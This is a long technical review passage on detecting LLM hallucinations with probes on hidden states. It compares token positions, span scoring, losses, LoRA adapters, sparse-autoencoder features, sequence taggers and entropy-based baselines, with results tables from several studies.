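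Gupta and Buscaldi's detector works token by token and reads ten sets of activations, five from attention modules and five from the feed-forward modules that follow them. To choose the modules, they averaged each one's activations separately over factual and hallucinated tokens, then computed the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. They kept the modules with the lowest similarity, expecting these to separate the two kinds of token best.

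Gupta and Buscaldi later repeated the experiment with ten modules picked at random. The generator was SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the task was to find the first token of each hallucinated span. The simplest classifier, a small neural network that scores each token on its own, reached an F1 of 0.44 with the random modules and 0.35 with the selected ones. Its recall rose from 0.39 to 0.56, so it found about 45 more of the 265 span beginnings in the test set, but its AUC fell from 0.900 to 0.854. Three more complex classifiers also had higher F1 scores with the random modules. Gupta and Buscaldi made only one random draw and trained with one random seed, so the result can't show that random modules are better, but it casts doubt on whether the selection rule helped much.

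Such a rule compares only the angle between two averages and ignores how widely individual tokens scatter around them. In a layer with two numbers per hidden state, factual tokens might average (10, 0) and hallucinated tokens (10, 1). The cosine similarity is 0.995, so the rule would skip this layer. But if individual tokens typically stray only 0.1 from their average, a linear probe can separate the two groups almost perfectly. In another layer, the averages might be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a similarity of 0. If tokens there stray by 5 in each direction, the groups overlap almost completely. Training a quick probe on each layer measures the separation directly.

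### Before, during or after the answer

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Connecticut and it writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". A probe could read the hidden state at the last token of the question, at a token of "Hartford", or at the end of the response. Many earlier researchers probed the end of the question or of the response because those positions are easy to find.

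Orgad and colleagues compared these positions on ten datasets. They let the models answer freely and had an instruction-following model pick out the "exact answer tokens", defined as the tokens that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct. In the example these are the tokens of "Hartford". They trained linear classifiers at each position, using validation data to choose the layer for each. The table gives AUCs for three of the datasets, including WinoBias, which tests whether a model resolves pronouns by gender stereotype.

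| Position | Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Mistral 7B, WinoBias | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, WinoBias | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Exact answer, last token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Second-to-last token of response | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last token of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

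The probe scored highest at the exact answer in every column, though the margin varied widely. On trivia, its score there was 0.14 higher than at the last token of the response with Mistral, but only 0.02 higher with Llama. In nearly all their models and datasets, Orgad and colleagues found that the signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer and rose again somewhat near the end.

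The probe's performance also depends on which token it reads. It did better on the last token of the answer than on the first token or the token just before the answer. The token just after the answer worked about as well as the last one. This makes sense because a model processes text from left to right. If the answer is "1962" and its first token is "196", the hidden state at that token can contain information about the question and about how well the model has learned the subject, but it can't reflect the final digit, which the model has not yet generated.

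These tests used responses with one answer each and trained a separate classifier for each position. A token-level probe for long text applies the same weights at every token, so there is no need to locate the answer first, but those weights must work at every position, including the first and last tokens of an answer. In a biography with forty names and dates, most of them are far from the end of the response. Orgad and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason to read at the entities, although they did not measure how well a single probe does this.

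Reading before the answer could allow a warning before the model has written anything false. Mrykhin and Malykh tested this by inserting a few extra vectors into the model's input, as though they were additional words, to improve the hidden state that the probe reads. They trained these vectors together with a linear probe and left the model's weights unchanged. On Qwen3-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, five vectors and the probe have 24,577 numbers to learn. Training on trivia took about 85 minutes on one H200 graphics processor, far longer than fitting a linear probe to stored hidden states.

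Near the end of the answer, the extra vectors raised the AUC on trivia from 0.762 to 0.856 with Qwen3-8B and from 0.755 to 0.868 with Qwen3-32B. They helped reliably in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen3-0.6B on medical questions, where both methods stayed close to guessing. The method also did better reading *before* the answer than an ordinary linear probe did reading after it in eight of nine combinations.

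That comparison shows that much of the information is already present before the first word of the answer. It doesn't show that the two positions are equally informative, because it changes the classifier and the position at once. Kadavath and colleagues' results also suggest that the information is present this early, as does their warning that such a score may largely measure how hard the question is.

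Whatever classifier is used, a score computed before the answer also can't separate right from wrong answers to the same question, because it is the same each time the model answers. Suresh and colleagues found that Llama 7B hallucinated 43% of its answers to trivia questions when it always chose the most likely token, and 77% when it sampled more freely. A reading taken at the end of the question would be identical in both cases. It also can't show which of the forty details in a biography is wrong, because it is taken before any of them are written.

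### Scoring a span from its tokens

Once a probe has scored every token, someone comparing it with labelled entities needs one number per entity. Suppose an answer dates an event to "March 14, 1962", where the month and year are right and the day is wrong, and the probe gives these invented scores:

| Token | March | 14 | , | 196 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

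The mean is 0.23, the last token scores 0.08 and span-max gives 0.72. With a threshold of 0.5, only span-max flags the date. If the year were wrong instead and the final "2" scored 0.72, reading the last token would catch the error too. Span-max always includes the last token, which Orgad and colleagues found most informative, but it also includes less informative positions, where a stray high score can cause a false alarm.

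Averaging token scores makes a single wrong token harder to detect in a longer span. If one wrong token scores 0.9 and every other token scores 0.05, the mean is 0.22 for a five-token span and 0.12 for a thirteen-token span.

Span-max has the opposite bias, because a longer span has more chances to trigger a false alarm. Suppose each token of a correct entity has a 2% chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A span of n tokens then triggers a false alarm with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2% for one token, 10% for five (the median length in Obeso and colleagues' data) and 23% for thirteen. In practice, token scores within a span tend to be correlated, which weakens the effect. Obeso and colleagues also use span-max in training to penalise any high score inside a supported span, which should reduce the bias further.

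Scoring a span by its highest token score favors longer spans, but this affects the measured AUC only if fabricated spans differ in length from supported ones. If fabricated spans are longer, a probe can look better than it is. When a probe's token scores are pure noise, the highest score across a fabricated span of m tokens and a supported span of n tokens is equally likely to fall on any token, so the fabricated span gets the higher score with probability m/(m + n). With eight fabricated tokens and five supported ones, the probe would have an AUC of 8/13, or about 0.62.

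Fabricated spans may be longer than supported ones, because Claude tends to mark the whole clause when a relation is false, and a true statement has no false relation that would lead it to mark more than a name or a date. However, Obeso and colleagues publish span lengths for fabricated and supported spans combined, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Two other results suggest that length is only part of the explanation. The AUC on Llama-3.1-8B's answers was broadly similar across entity types, including dates, people and organisations. Dates probably vary less in length than organisation names, so the probe should do worse on dates if the score depended mostly on length. Obeso and colleagues also apply span-max to token entropy and to perplexity, which measures how improbable each chosen token was. These simpler methods can also benefit from any advantage that length gives, yet they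 score well below the probe on long text. Length is therefore less likely to distort the comparison between methods than the absolute AUC of any one of them. Comparing fabricated and supported spans of the same length would test the effect of length directly, as would reporting the AUC of span length alone.

This issue may be larger for the mathematics problems in the same study. These have no marked entities, so Obeso and colleagues score each solution by its highest-scoring token. If incorrect solutions tend to be longer, perhaps because the problems are harder, a probe that outputs pure noise would again score above 0.5. With such a probe, a wrong solution twice as long as a right one would get the higher score two times in three.

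### Which choices delay the score

In streaming detection, a probe can use only the tokens written so far. The choice of layer doesn't delay detection, since even a probe on the last layer can score a token before the model writes the next one. Reading every layer of a token doesn't delay it either, though it takes more memory and computation. CLAP scores a response only after it ends, because Suresh and colleagues trained it on the final token.

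Token position matters much more. A probe can read the end of the question before the answer starts, and the first token of an entity as soon as the model generates it. The last token of an entity is harder to use live, because it is often unclear whether the entity is complete. After "Martin Luther King", the model may write "Jr." or end the name there. The next token usually shows which. Waiting for it probably loses little accuracy, since Orgad and colleagues found the token just after the answer about as informative as the answer's last token. Any method that reads the end of the response has to wait for the whole response.

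Taking the mean over a span also requires knowing where the span ends. Span-max can flag an entity before it is complete, because the maximum can't fall as more tokens are scored. In the example above, the date crosses the threshold at "14", and it stays flagged whatever the remaining three tokens score. Span-max has to wait for the end of the entity only to judge that it is not hallucinated, since a later token could still raise the maximum above the threshold.

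In live use, nobody has marked the spans either. Obeso and colleagues' abstention experiment stops the model as soon as any token exceeds a threshold. This is equivalent to applying span-max to the entire answer, so the length bias is greater. If each token of a correct answer had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, a 500-token answer would have a 39% chance of triggering at least one. A threshold that works for one-line answers may therefore be far too low for long ones.

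Mrykhin and Malykh's inserted vectors usually worked best at the beginning of the input, where they alter every hidden state that follows. A live system would have to either generate text with the vectors in place, which could change what the model writes, or generate it without them and then process it a second time with them. Placing the vectors only at the end would avoid this problem, but that worked best in only one of nine cases.

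Some of Gupta and Buscaldi's classifiers also can't give a score until the text is finished, because they read the tokens after a given point as well as those before it. On SmolLM2's answers, the classifier that reads in both directions with the help of BERT, an older language model, gave fewer false alarms about where hallucinated spans began than the network that scores each token on its own, with a precision of 0.54 against 0.32. But it missed more of those beginnings, with a recall of 0.23 against 0.39, and its F1 score was slightly worse.

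## The classifier: linear, nonlinear or fine-tuned

Once the layer and token are chosen, a classifier turns the hidden state into a score. The simplest classifier is a weighted sum. Researchers have added capacity either by using a neural network as the classifier or by training adapters in the layers beneath it. Adapters have produced the clearer gains, but they also change what the model writes.

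### The training loss

Training adjusts a probe to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the labels. Obeso and colleagues use the same probe loss for linear and LoRA probes. It builds on binary cross-entropy (BCE), which for a score p is −ln p if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if the label is 0. A fabricated token that scores 0.9 therefore adds 0.11 to the loss, while one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30. The loss for a whole answer is

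L = (1 − ω) × Σᵢ cᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σₛ BCE(yₛ, highest p in s)

The first sum runs over every token i, with label yᵢ and score pᵢ. The factor cᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a marked entity and 1 for the rest, so that the many easy background tokens don't dominate the total. The second sum runs over the marked spans s and compares each span's label with its highest token score. The mixing weight ω increases from 0 to 1 during training.

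The phrase "born in 2002" shows why the second sum is there. Suppose only the final digits are wrong, the whole phrase carries the label "fabricated", and the probe gives these invented scores:

| Token | born | in | 20 | 02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Cross-entropy | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0.11 |

The probe gives the error a high score and the harmless words low ones. The token-wise loss is still 6.32 before weighting and 63.2 after it, almost all of it from "born", "in" and "20". Training on this loss alone would push the probe to flag those words too. The span-max loss uses only the highest score, 0.9, and comes to 0.11, so training on it would barely change the scores. If the phrase were correct, the same scores would give a span-max loss of 2.30, because a single high score inside a supported span is a false alarm.

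The span-max term appeared in earlier work on monitoring activations, including Tillman and Mossing's *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025). It works poorly on its own at the start of training because it uses only the token that currently scores highest in each span, and in an untrained probe that token is arbitrary. The token-wise term gives feedback on every token, so Obeso and colleagues begin with it and let span-max dominate later.

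As ω approaches 1, this schedule removes almost all of the penalty for high scores outside the marked spans, because background tokens appear only in the first sum. The long-text evaluation would not include these scores because it covers only marked spans, but they would trigger a live system that stops at any high-scoring token. However, if the sums are implemented exactly as written, the token-wise term keeps most of its influence until very late in the schedule. For the example phrase at ω = 0.9, it still contributes 6.3 to the loss, while span-max contributes 0.09.

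### What the adapters change

A linear probe can use only what the model already computes to predict the next token. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) lets training change that computation with modest computing resources. A layer multiplies its input by large matrices of weights. LoRA leaves each such matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. Training adjusts only A, B and the probe. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, and together they hold about 262,000 numbers.

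Obeso and colleagues insert adapters into every layer below the probe. These can, for example, make the model carry more information about a person's name forward to the token of a birth year, where the probe reads it. On LongFact answers, LoRA probes beat linear probes in all five models they tested:

| Model | AUC, linear | AUC, LoRA | Recall at 10% false positives, linear | Recall at 10% false positives, LoRA |
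|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.854 | 0.894 | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.867 | 0.905 | 64.5% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.820 | 0.873 | 53.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.838 | 0.895 | 54.3% | 66.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.848 | 0.889 | 57.5% | 67.6% |

The gain does not seem to need much data. The probes for Gemma, Qwen and Mistral were trained on less than a tenth as many answers as those for the two Llama models, and their AUC rose by at least as much. Training also takes little computing, with a LoRA probe for Llama-3.1-8B needing less than two hours on one H100 GPU for the full dataset. Labels cost more, at about $0.70 per long answer, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 long answers in the training pool.

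The gain from adapters is less consistent on text unlike the probes' training data. On Llama-3.3-70B's solutions to math problems, adapters raised the AUC from 0.864 to 0.875 but lowered recall at a 10% false positive rate from 68.8% to 64.8%.

### What the adapters cost

A LoRA probe adds adapters to the model that writes the text. The adapters change the model's hidden states and, through the remaining layers, its next-token probabilities, so developers who had tested the original model would have to test it again with the probe attached.

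To limit the change, Obeso and colleagues add a second term to the training objective:

total loss = (1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × regularisation loss

They tried two kinds of regularisation. The first is ordinary language-modelling loss, which rewards the model for predicting the next token of the training text. The second is KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. At one position it is

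KL = Σ P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v))

where the sum runs over every possible next token v, P is its probability in the adapted model and Q its probability in the original. Suppose the original gives "2009" a probability of 70% and "2010" the other 30%, and the adapted model gives each 50%. The KL divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.087. It is 0 only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

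The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult user requests. A win rate of 50% means equal quality. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Probe | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
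| LoRA, no regularisation | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, language-modelling loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, language-modelling loss, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| LoRA, KL divergence, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL divergence, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

Without regularisation, the adapters lower the model's MMLU score by 7.5 points and make its answers noticeably worse. With KL regularisation at 0.5, both measures return to their original level and the AUC drops by only 0.004. In the two-token example, a KL divergence of 0.005 corresponds to moving "2009" from 70% to roughly 65%. Language-modelling loss is a less reliable safeguard because it trains the model to reproduce particular tokens in the training text, not to keep its original probabilities. A higher λ can therefore increase the KL divergence,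 as it does here.

The win rate of 52.8% is probably not a real improvement. At λ = 0.9999, the training objective is almost entirely to match the original model, so the win rate should be close to 50%, but it was 46.3%, with a 90% confidence interval that excludes 50%. Deviations of two or three points are therefore weak evidence of a real change in either direction.

The main LoRA scores that Obeso and colleagues report, including those in the five-model comparison above, come from training with a language-modelling loss at λ = 0.01. On Llama-3.1-8B, the model trained this way loses about two in three comparisons with the original. The score of 0.890 is therefore more relevant for a system that uses the same model to generate and monitor text.

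Those AUCs were also measured on text that the original model wrote, before it had adapters. In live use the adapted model writes the text, and its errors may differ. KL regularisation helps here too, because a model that writes almost the same text should make almost the same mistakes.

### When the probe makes the model more cautious

Some of the changes to the models' answers may be welcome. Obeso and colleagues print four pairs of answers from Llama models with and without lightly regularised adapters, all with the probe on the last layer. Asked for the name of a referee, Llama-3.3-70B confidently gives a wrong name. The adapted version also gives a wrong name, but immediately adds that it can't confirm it. Asked to solve the anagram "O UGLY NINE", the original answers "Lynyrd Skynyrd", which doesn't fit the letters, while the adapted version answers that it can't solve it. On a question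 about treating mania after childbirth, the adapted version is less specific about doses and more careful about lithium and breastfeeding. In the fourth pair, the adapted Llama-3.1-8B cites studies of collagen for arthritis, then writes that it couldn't find them when it reaches the reference list.

Only last-layer probes had this effect, possibly because the model computes its next token from the hidden state at that layer. Training that state to indicate a fabrication could make the same information available when the model generates the words that follow. This would fit the referee and collagen answers, in which the model writes a false detail and then retracts it. But these are only a few selected examples.

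In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) set out to produce this effect. Their questions come with documents, and they count anything the documents don't support as a hallucination. To prevent models from answering from memory, they used Wikipedia facts whose sources date from after 23 May 2024, and for half of the questions they withheld the passage with the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the hallucinated tokens in the responses of four Llama and Mistral models. The detector is a three-layer neural network attached to the model's middle layer and trained together with LoRA adapters throughout the model. The loss adds the detector's token-wise cross-entropy to the language-modelling loss, with equal weight.

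On Llama 2 7B, the AUC for separating hallucinated from supported tokens by their middle-layer hidden states rose from 0.789 to 0.896. The share of the model's responses containing a hallucination fell from 57.0% to 13.3%, while the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 23.0% to 45.2%, close to the ideal of 50%. Fine-tuning the same model on correct answers, without a detector, reduced the share of responses containing a hallucination only to 43.8%, and it increased hallucinations on questions answerable from the documents.

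Most of that improvement is due to Llama 2 7B being so poor at the task. Joint training reduced the hallucination rate of Qwen3-4B, a newer model, from an already low 5.6% of responses to 3.6%. Ridder and colleagues note that they did not track performance on other benchmarks, where the LoRA probes of Obeso and colleagues made the model worse. Keeping the language-modelling objective barely weakens detection. When Ridder and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for detection alone, its AUC rose only from 0.927 to 0.931.

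They also compared RAGognizer on Qwen3-4B with a KL-regularised LoRA probe that Obeso and colleagues had trained for Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives AUCs for single tokens and for whole responses:

| Test set | What the score covers | RAGognizer | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGognize (RAGognizer's own) | token | 0.933 | 0.700 |
| RAGTruth, questions | token | 0.903 | 0.701 |
| HDM-Bench | token | 0.770 | 0.764 |
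| HaluEval, questions | response | 0.904 | 0.949 |
| ConflictQA, no documents | response | 0.693 | 0.723 |

RAGognizer does far better on the first two sets, but the LoRA probe does better on the last two, including the one where a model has only its own knowledge to draw on. The two detectors differ in model, training data, layer and head, but the pattern suggests that the match between training data and task matters more than the classifier's design. The LoRA probe learned to detect false claims about the world, while RAGognizer learned to detect claims that are missing from a document.

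### Neural networks on an unchanged model

A neural network on top of the hidden state doesn't change the model's text, and it could help if fabrication shows up in a form that a weighted sum can't detect. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are fabricated while tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are supported. No linear probe can separate them. Each pair of points averages to (0, 0), so a weighted sum plus a constant b has the same average, b, over each pair. It therefore can't be positive for both fabricated tokens and negative for both supported ones. A network with one hidden layer can separate them by computing |x₁ + x₂|, which is 2 for the fabricated tokens and 0 for the supported ones.

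Such patterns may be rare in practice, because the model's layers are themselves a deep neural network and may already have computed the useful combinations. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) trains random forests, which combine many decision trees, alongside linear probes, citing evidence that some features in language models are nonlinear.

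Liang and Wang (2025) directly compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the standard kind of small neural network, on long text in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*. They trained both on Qwen 2.5 7B with labels from Obeso and colleagues' dataset. On LongFact answers, they report an AUC of 0.953 for the MLP and 0.902 for the linear probe. But the reported AUC and accuracy are identical to four decimal places in every probe result, although they measure different things.

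The remaining figures suggest that the numbers are accuracies. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, both probes' precision and recall are consistent with these accuracies if about 2.9% of tokens are hallucinated. A detector that never flagged anything would then be 97.1% accurate, better than the linear probe (96.5%) and the MLP (95.5%). Recall at 10% false positives is easier to interpret. On that measure, the MLP gains 1.3 points over the linear probe on LongFact and 3.5 on HealthBench, much less than the 8 to 12 points that adapters add. It gains 52 points on trivia, but the linear probe caught only 17% of hallucinations there. Obeso and colleagues' linear probes did far better, so something other than linearity may have held this one back.

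Another way to add structure is to use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) found a feature in Llama-3.1-8B that responds to numbers and times that the supplied document doesn't support, such as "at the age of 34" when the document gives no age.

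Their detector, RAGLens, takes the highest value of each feature over the whole response and keeps the features that are most informative about the label. It then adds up a separately learned curve for each one:

score = β + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + …

where β is a constant and z₁, z₂ and so on are the feature values. A curve can be flat up to some level and then rise steeply, which a single weight can't represent. But the model has no terms for combinations of features, so it could not solve the toy problem with four points. Xiong and colleagues compared this additive model with logistic regression (the same form as a linear probe), an MLP and boosted decision trees, using the same features. The additive model consistently did better than logistic regression and also beat the other two, which can represent combinations. If combinations of features carried much of the signal, the MLP and the trees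 should have had the advantage, unless they had too little data to learn them.

RAGLens reached an AUC of 0.841 on Llama 2 7B's responses in RAGTruth, against 0.711 for Azaria and Mitchell's neural network. It isn't clear how much of this gap is due to the sparse features, because RAGLens also uses all the tokens, while Azaria and Mitchell designed their method to use one. Xiong and colleagues also found that features worked better before the step that sets most of them to zero. On Llama 3.2 1B, skipping that step raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.1% on RAGTruth and from 56.4% to 68.7% on TofuEval, a set of dialogue summaries. Before that step, each feature is a weighted sum of the hidden state, so sparsity seems to make the detector easier to interpret but somewhat less accurate.

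*HalluSAE* (2026) uses sparse features with a simpler classifier, a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. This penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, drives many weights to exactly zero and leaves a short list of features that a person can inspect. Tillman and Mossing saw no difference in performance when they swapped it for a penalty on squared weights. RAGLens and HalluSAE both train on one label per response, so neither learns directly which token is wrong. Xiong and colleagues trace a verdict back to tokens afterwards by finding where the responsible features were most active.

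### Marking where a fabrication begins

The probes described so far score each token separately. Gupta and Buscaldi instead treat a hallucination as a sequence with a start and a continuation. Their classifiers give each token one of three tags: B for the first token of a hallucinated span, I for a later token inside it, and O for everything else. Finding the B tokens is the hard part because they make up just 2.4% of the SmolLM2 tokens in the test sets and 0.5% of the Mistral 7B tokens.

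The simplest of the five classifiers is an MLP that tags each token on its own. The second is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text forwards and backwards, carrying information from token to token. The third adds a conditional random field (CRF), which selects the best sequence of tags as a whole. The fourth adds an attention layer to the third, and the fifth combines a CRF with BERT.

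A CRF multiplies, in effect, how well each tag fits its token by how plausible each tag is after the one before. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities for the end of "in 1962":

| Token | in | 196 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| I | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Choosing the best tag for each token gives O, O, I, which is invalid because a span can't continue before it has begun. If a CRF only ruled out such sequences, it would choose O, B, I, with a product of 0.158, over O, O, O, with 0.072, and correctly mark "196" as the start of the error. But a CRF also learns how often one tag follows another. If it has learned that B follows O 2% of the time, O follows O 98% of the time and I follows B 90% of the time, then O, B, I drops to 0.003 and O, O, O to 0.069, so the CRF chooses O, O, O and misses the error.

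The published results on span beginnings fit this picture. In each case the classifier reads the hidden states of the model that wrote the text:

| Model | Measure | MLP | BiLSTM | BiLSTM with CRF | BiLSTM with attention and CRF | BERT with CRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 (1.7B) | Precision | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| SmolLM2 (1.7B) | Recall | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
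| SmolLM2 (1.7B) | F1 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | Precision | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | Recall | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | F1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | Precision | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | Recall | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Mistral 7B | F1 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

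Adding a CRF to the BiLSTM raises precision and lowers recall on all three models, but changes F1 little. On SmolLM2, about 100 of the MLP's roughly 320 flags were correct, compared with about 60 of roughly 110 for BERT with a CRF. Someone who has to check every flag by hand might prefer the shorter list, even though it misses more errors.

A plain MLP could also produce a shorter list by flagging only its highest-scoring tokens. To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, Gupta and Buscaldi use the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Random scores would give 0.024 on SmolLM2's text. The MLP reached 0.330 and BERT with a CRF reached 0.362, while their AUCs were nearly equal. Much of the difference in precision therefore comes from how many tokens each classifier flags, and only a little from better ranking.

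Even that small advantage isn't stable. With the ten random modules of SmolLM2 instead of the selected ones, the MLP scored 0.380 and the three BiLSTM versions between 0.252 and 0.313. On Mistral's text, the BiLSTM with attention and a CRF did best at 0.221, the MLP scored 0.172 and BERT with a CRF only 0.043. The Mistral test set contains 57 span beginnings, so the gap in recall between the MLP and the BiLSTM with attention amounts to about three of them. (In some pairings, reading the text with a different model helped more than changing the classifier.)

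### When extra capacity pays

The results so far favour adding adapters inside the model over putting a larger head on top of it. A larger head can only use the hidden states the model produces, and the model's attention has already gathered much of the earlier text into each of them. Adapters can change what the model gathers. That may be why they improved recall on long answers by 8 to 12 points in five models, while the gains from neural heads and taggers were smaller or varied between models.

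Suppose a text from Llama-3.1-8B contains 1,000 entities, 100 of them fabricated, and each probe's threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 90 of the 900 true ones. A linear probe would catch about 59 of the fabrications and a LoRA probe about 68. Catching nine more errors with the same number of false alarms is worthwhile if the operator is free to alter the model. With KL regularisation, the change seems harmless on the two broad tests, though they might not reveal a loss in some narrow skill.

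An operator who has to keep the model's output unchanged can still use a LoRA probe by generating text with the original model and processing it with a second, adapted copy. A linear probe needs less compute because it doesn't require running a second model. An MLP is worth trying on the same stored hidden states, provided that both probes use the same loss, layer and training data.

A classifier with more capacity may score higher partly because it learns more of the annotator's mistakes, which the test labels share. Manually checking the entities on which the linear and LoRA probes disagree would show how many of the nine extra catches are real errors.

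## What hidden states add to token probabilities, entropy and asking the model

A language model's next-token probabilities provide a measure of uncertainty that needs no labels or extra training. A probe on the hidden states is therefore worth building only if it catches errors that the probabilities miss. It catches many more errors than they do on long answers. Its advantage is smaller on short answers, and work from October 2026 suggests that much of it can disappear when the probe is compared with a classifier trained on the probabilities.

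### Perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy

The perplexity of a token is the inverse of the probability p that the model gave it:

perplexity = exp(−ln p) = 1/p

A token with a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4. Token entropy depends on all the candidates, not just the chosen one:

H = −Σ P(v) × ln P(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. H is 0 when one token has all the probability, and ln n when n tokens share it equally.

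Both numbers measure how unsure the model is about the next token, which is not the same as being unsure about the facts. Here are two invented examples, with each word or year treated as one token:

| Text so far | Candidates for the next token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Critics thought the novel was" | excellent 30%, superb 25%, brilliant 25%, outstanding 20% | 1.38 |
| "The novel came out in" | 1962 95%, 1961 5% | 0.20 |

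The four adjectives express the same opinion, so the entropy is high even though that opinion is not in doubt. The entropy for the year is low, but if the novel came out in 1961, the model will nearly always write the wrong date. Mrykhin and Malykh call the first problem a basic limit of token-level measures, since a token can be improbable just because the sentence could be worded or constructed differently.

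Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, compares answers by meaning instead of wording. The model answers the same question several times, and a judging model puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. The entropy formula is the same as before, but it sums over clusters, and each cluster's probability is its share of the samples. If ten samples date the novel to 1962 six times, to 1961 three times and to "the early 1950s" once, the semantic entropy is 0.90. Ten different adjectives with the same meaning would give 0. Ten repetitions of the same wrong year would also give 0, so semantic entropy can't detect an error the model makes consistently.

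It is also awkward to apply to long text. Obeso and colleagues cut the answer just before each entity, sample ten continuations of up to twice the entity's length, and have GPT-4.1 cluster them. The score depends only on the text before the entity, so it is the same whether the entity the model then wrote is right or wrong. The continuations can also differ for reasons unrelated to accuracy. After "She moved to Geneva in", one might give a year and another "search of work", and both could be true.

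Token entropy does have the advantage of being available earlier than a probe's score. The model computes it from the previous token's hidden state, before generating the token, whereas a probe can score a token only once the model has begun to process it.

### Why token probabilities flag too much

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a problem this is in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, the preprint of *HalluEntity*. Their 157 biographies contain 18,785 entities, 15% of them hallucinated. They use "entity" more broadly than Obeso and colleagues, for any meaningful unit of text, such as "strategic thinking". They label neutral words such as "he" as not hallucinated.

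They compared five scores, including likelihood, which is −ln p and ranks tokens in the same order as perplexity. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) is meant to discount differences in wording. Suppose the model writes "film" with a probability of 40%, and the alternatives include "movie" at 35% and "book" at 10%. The likelihood score is −ln 0.40 = 0.92. CCP counts "movie" as agreeing with "film" and "book" as contradicting it, and ignores candidates that do neither, so the score drops to −ln(0.75/0.85) = 0.13. SAR gives more weight to tokens whose removal changes the meaning of the sentence. Focus scores only keywords, adjusts for how rare each word is, and passes uncertainty on from earlier tokens to later ones that attend to them.

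The table shows the results when Llama 3 8B computes the probabilities. Precision and recall are for the threshold that gives the best F1 score.

| Score | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| CCP | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

At its best threshold, CCP flags every entity, which gives a precision of 15% and a recall of 100%. Likelihood and entropy do barely better. Larger models usually made a difference of less than 0.01.

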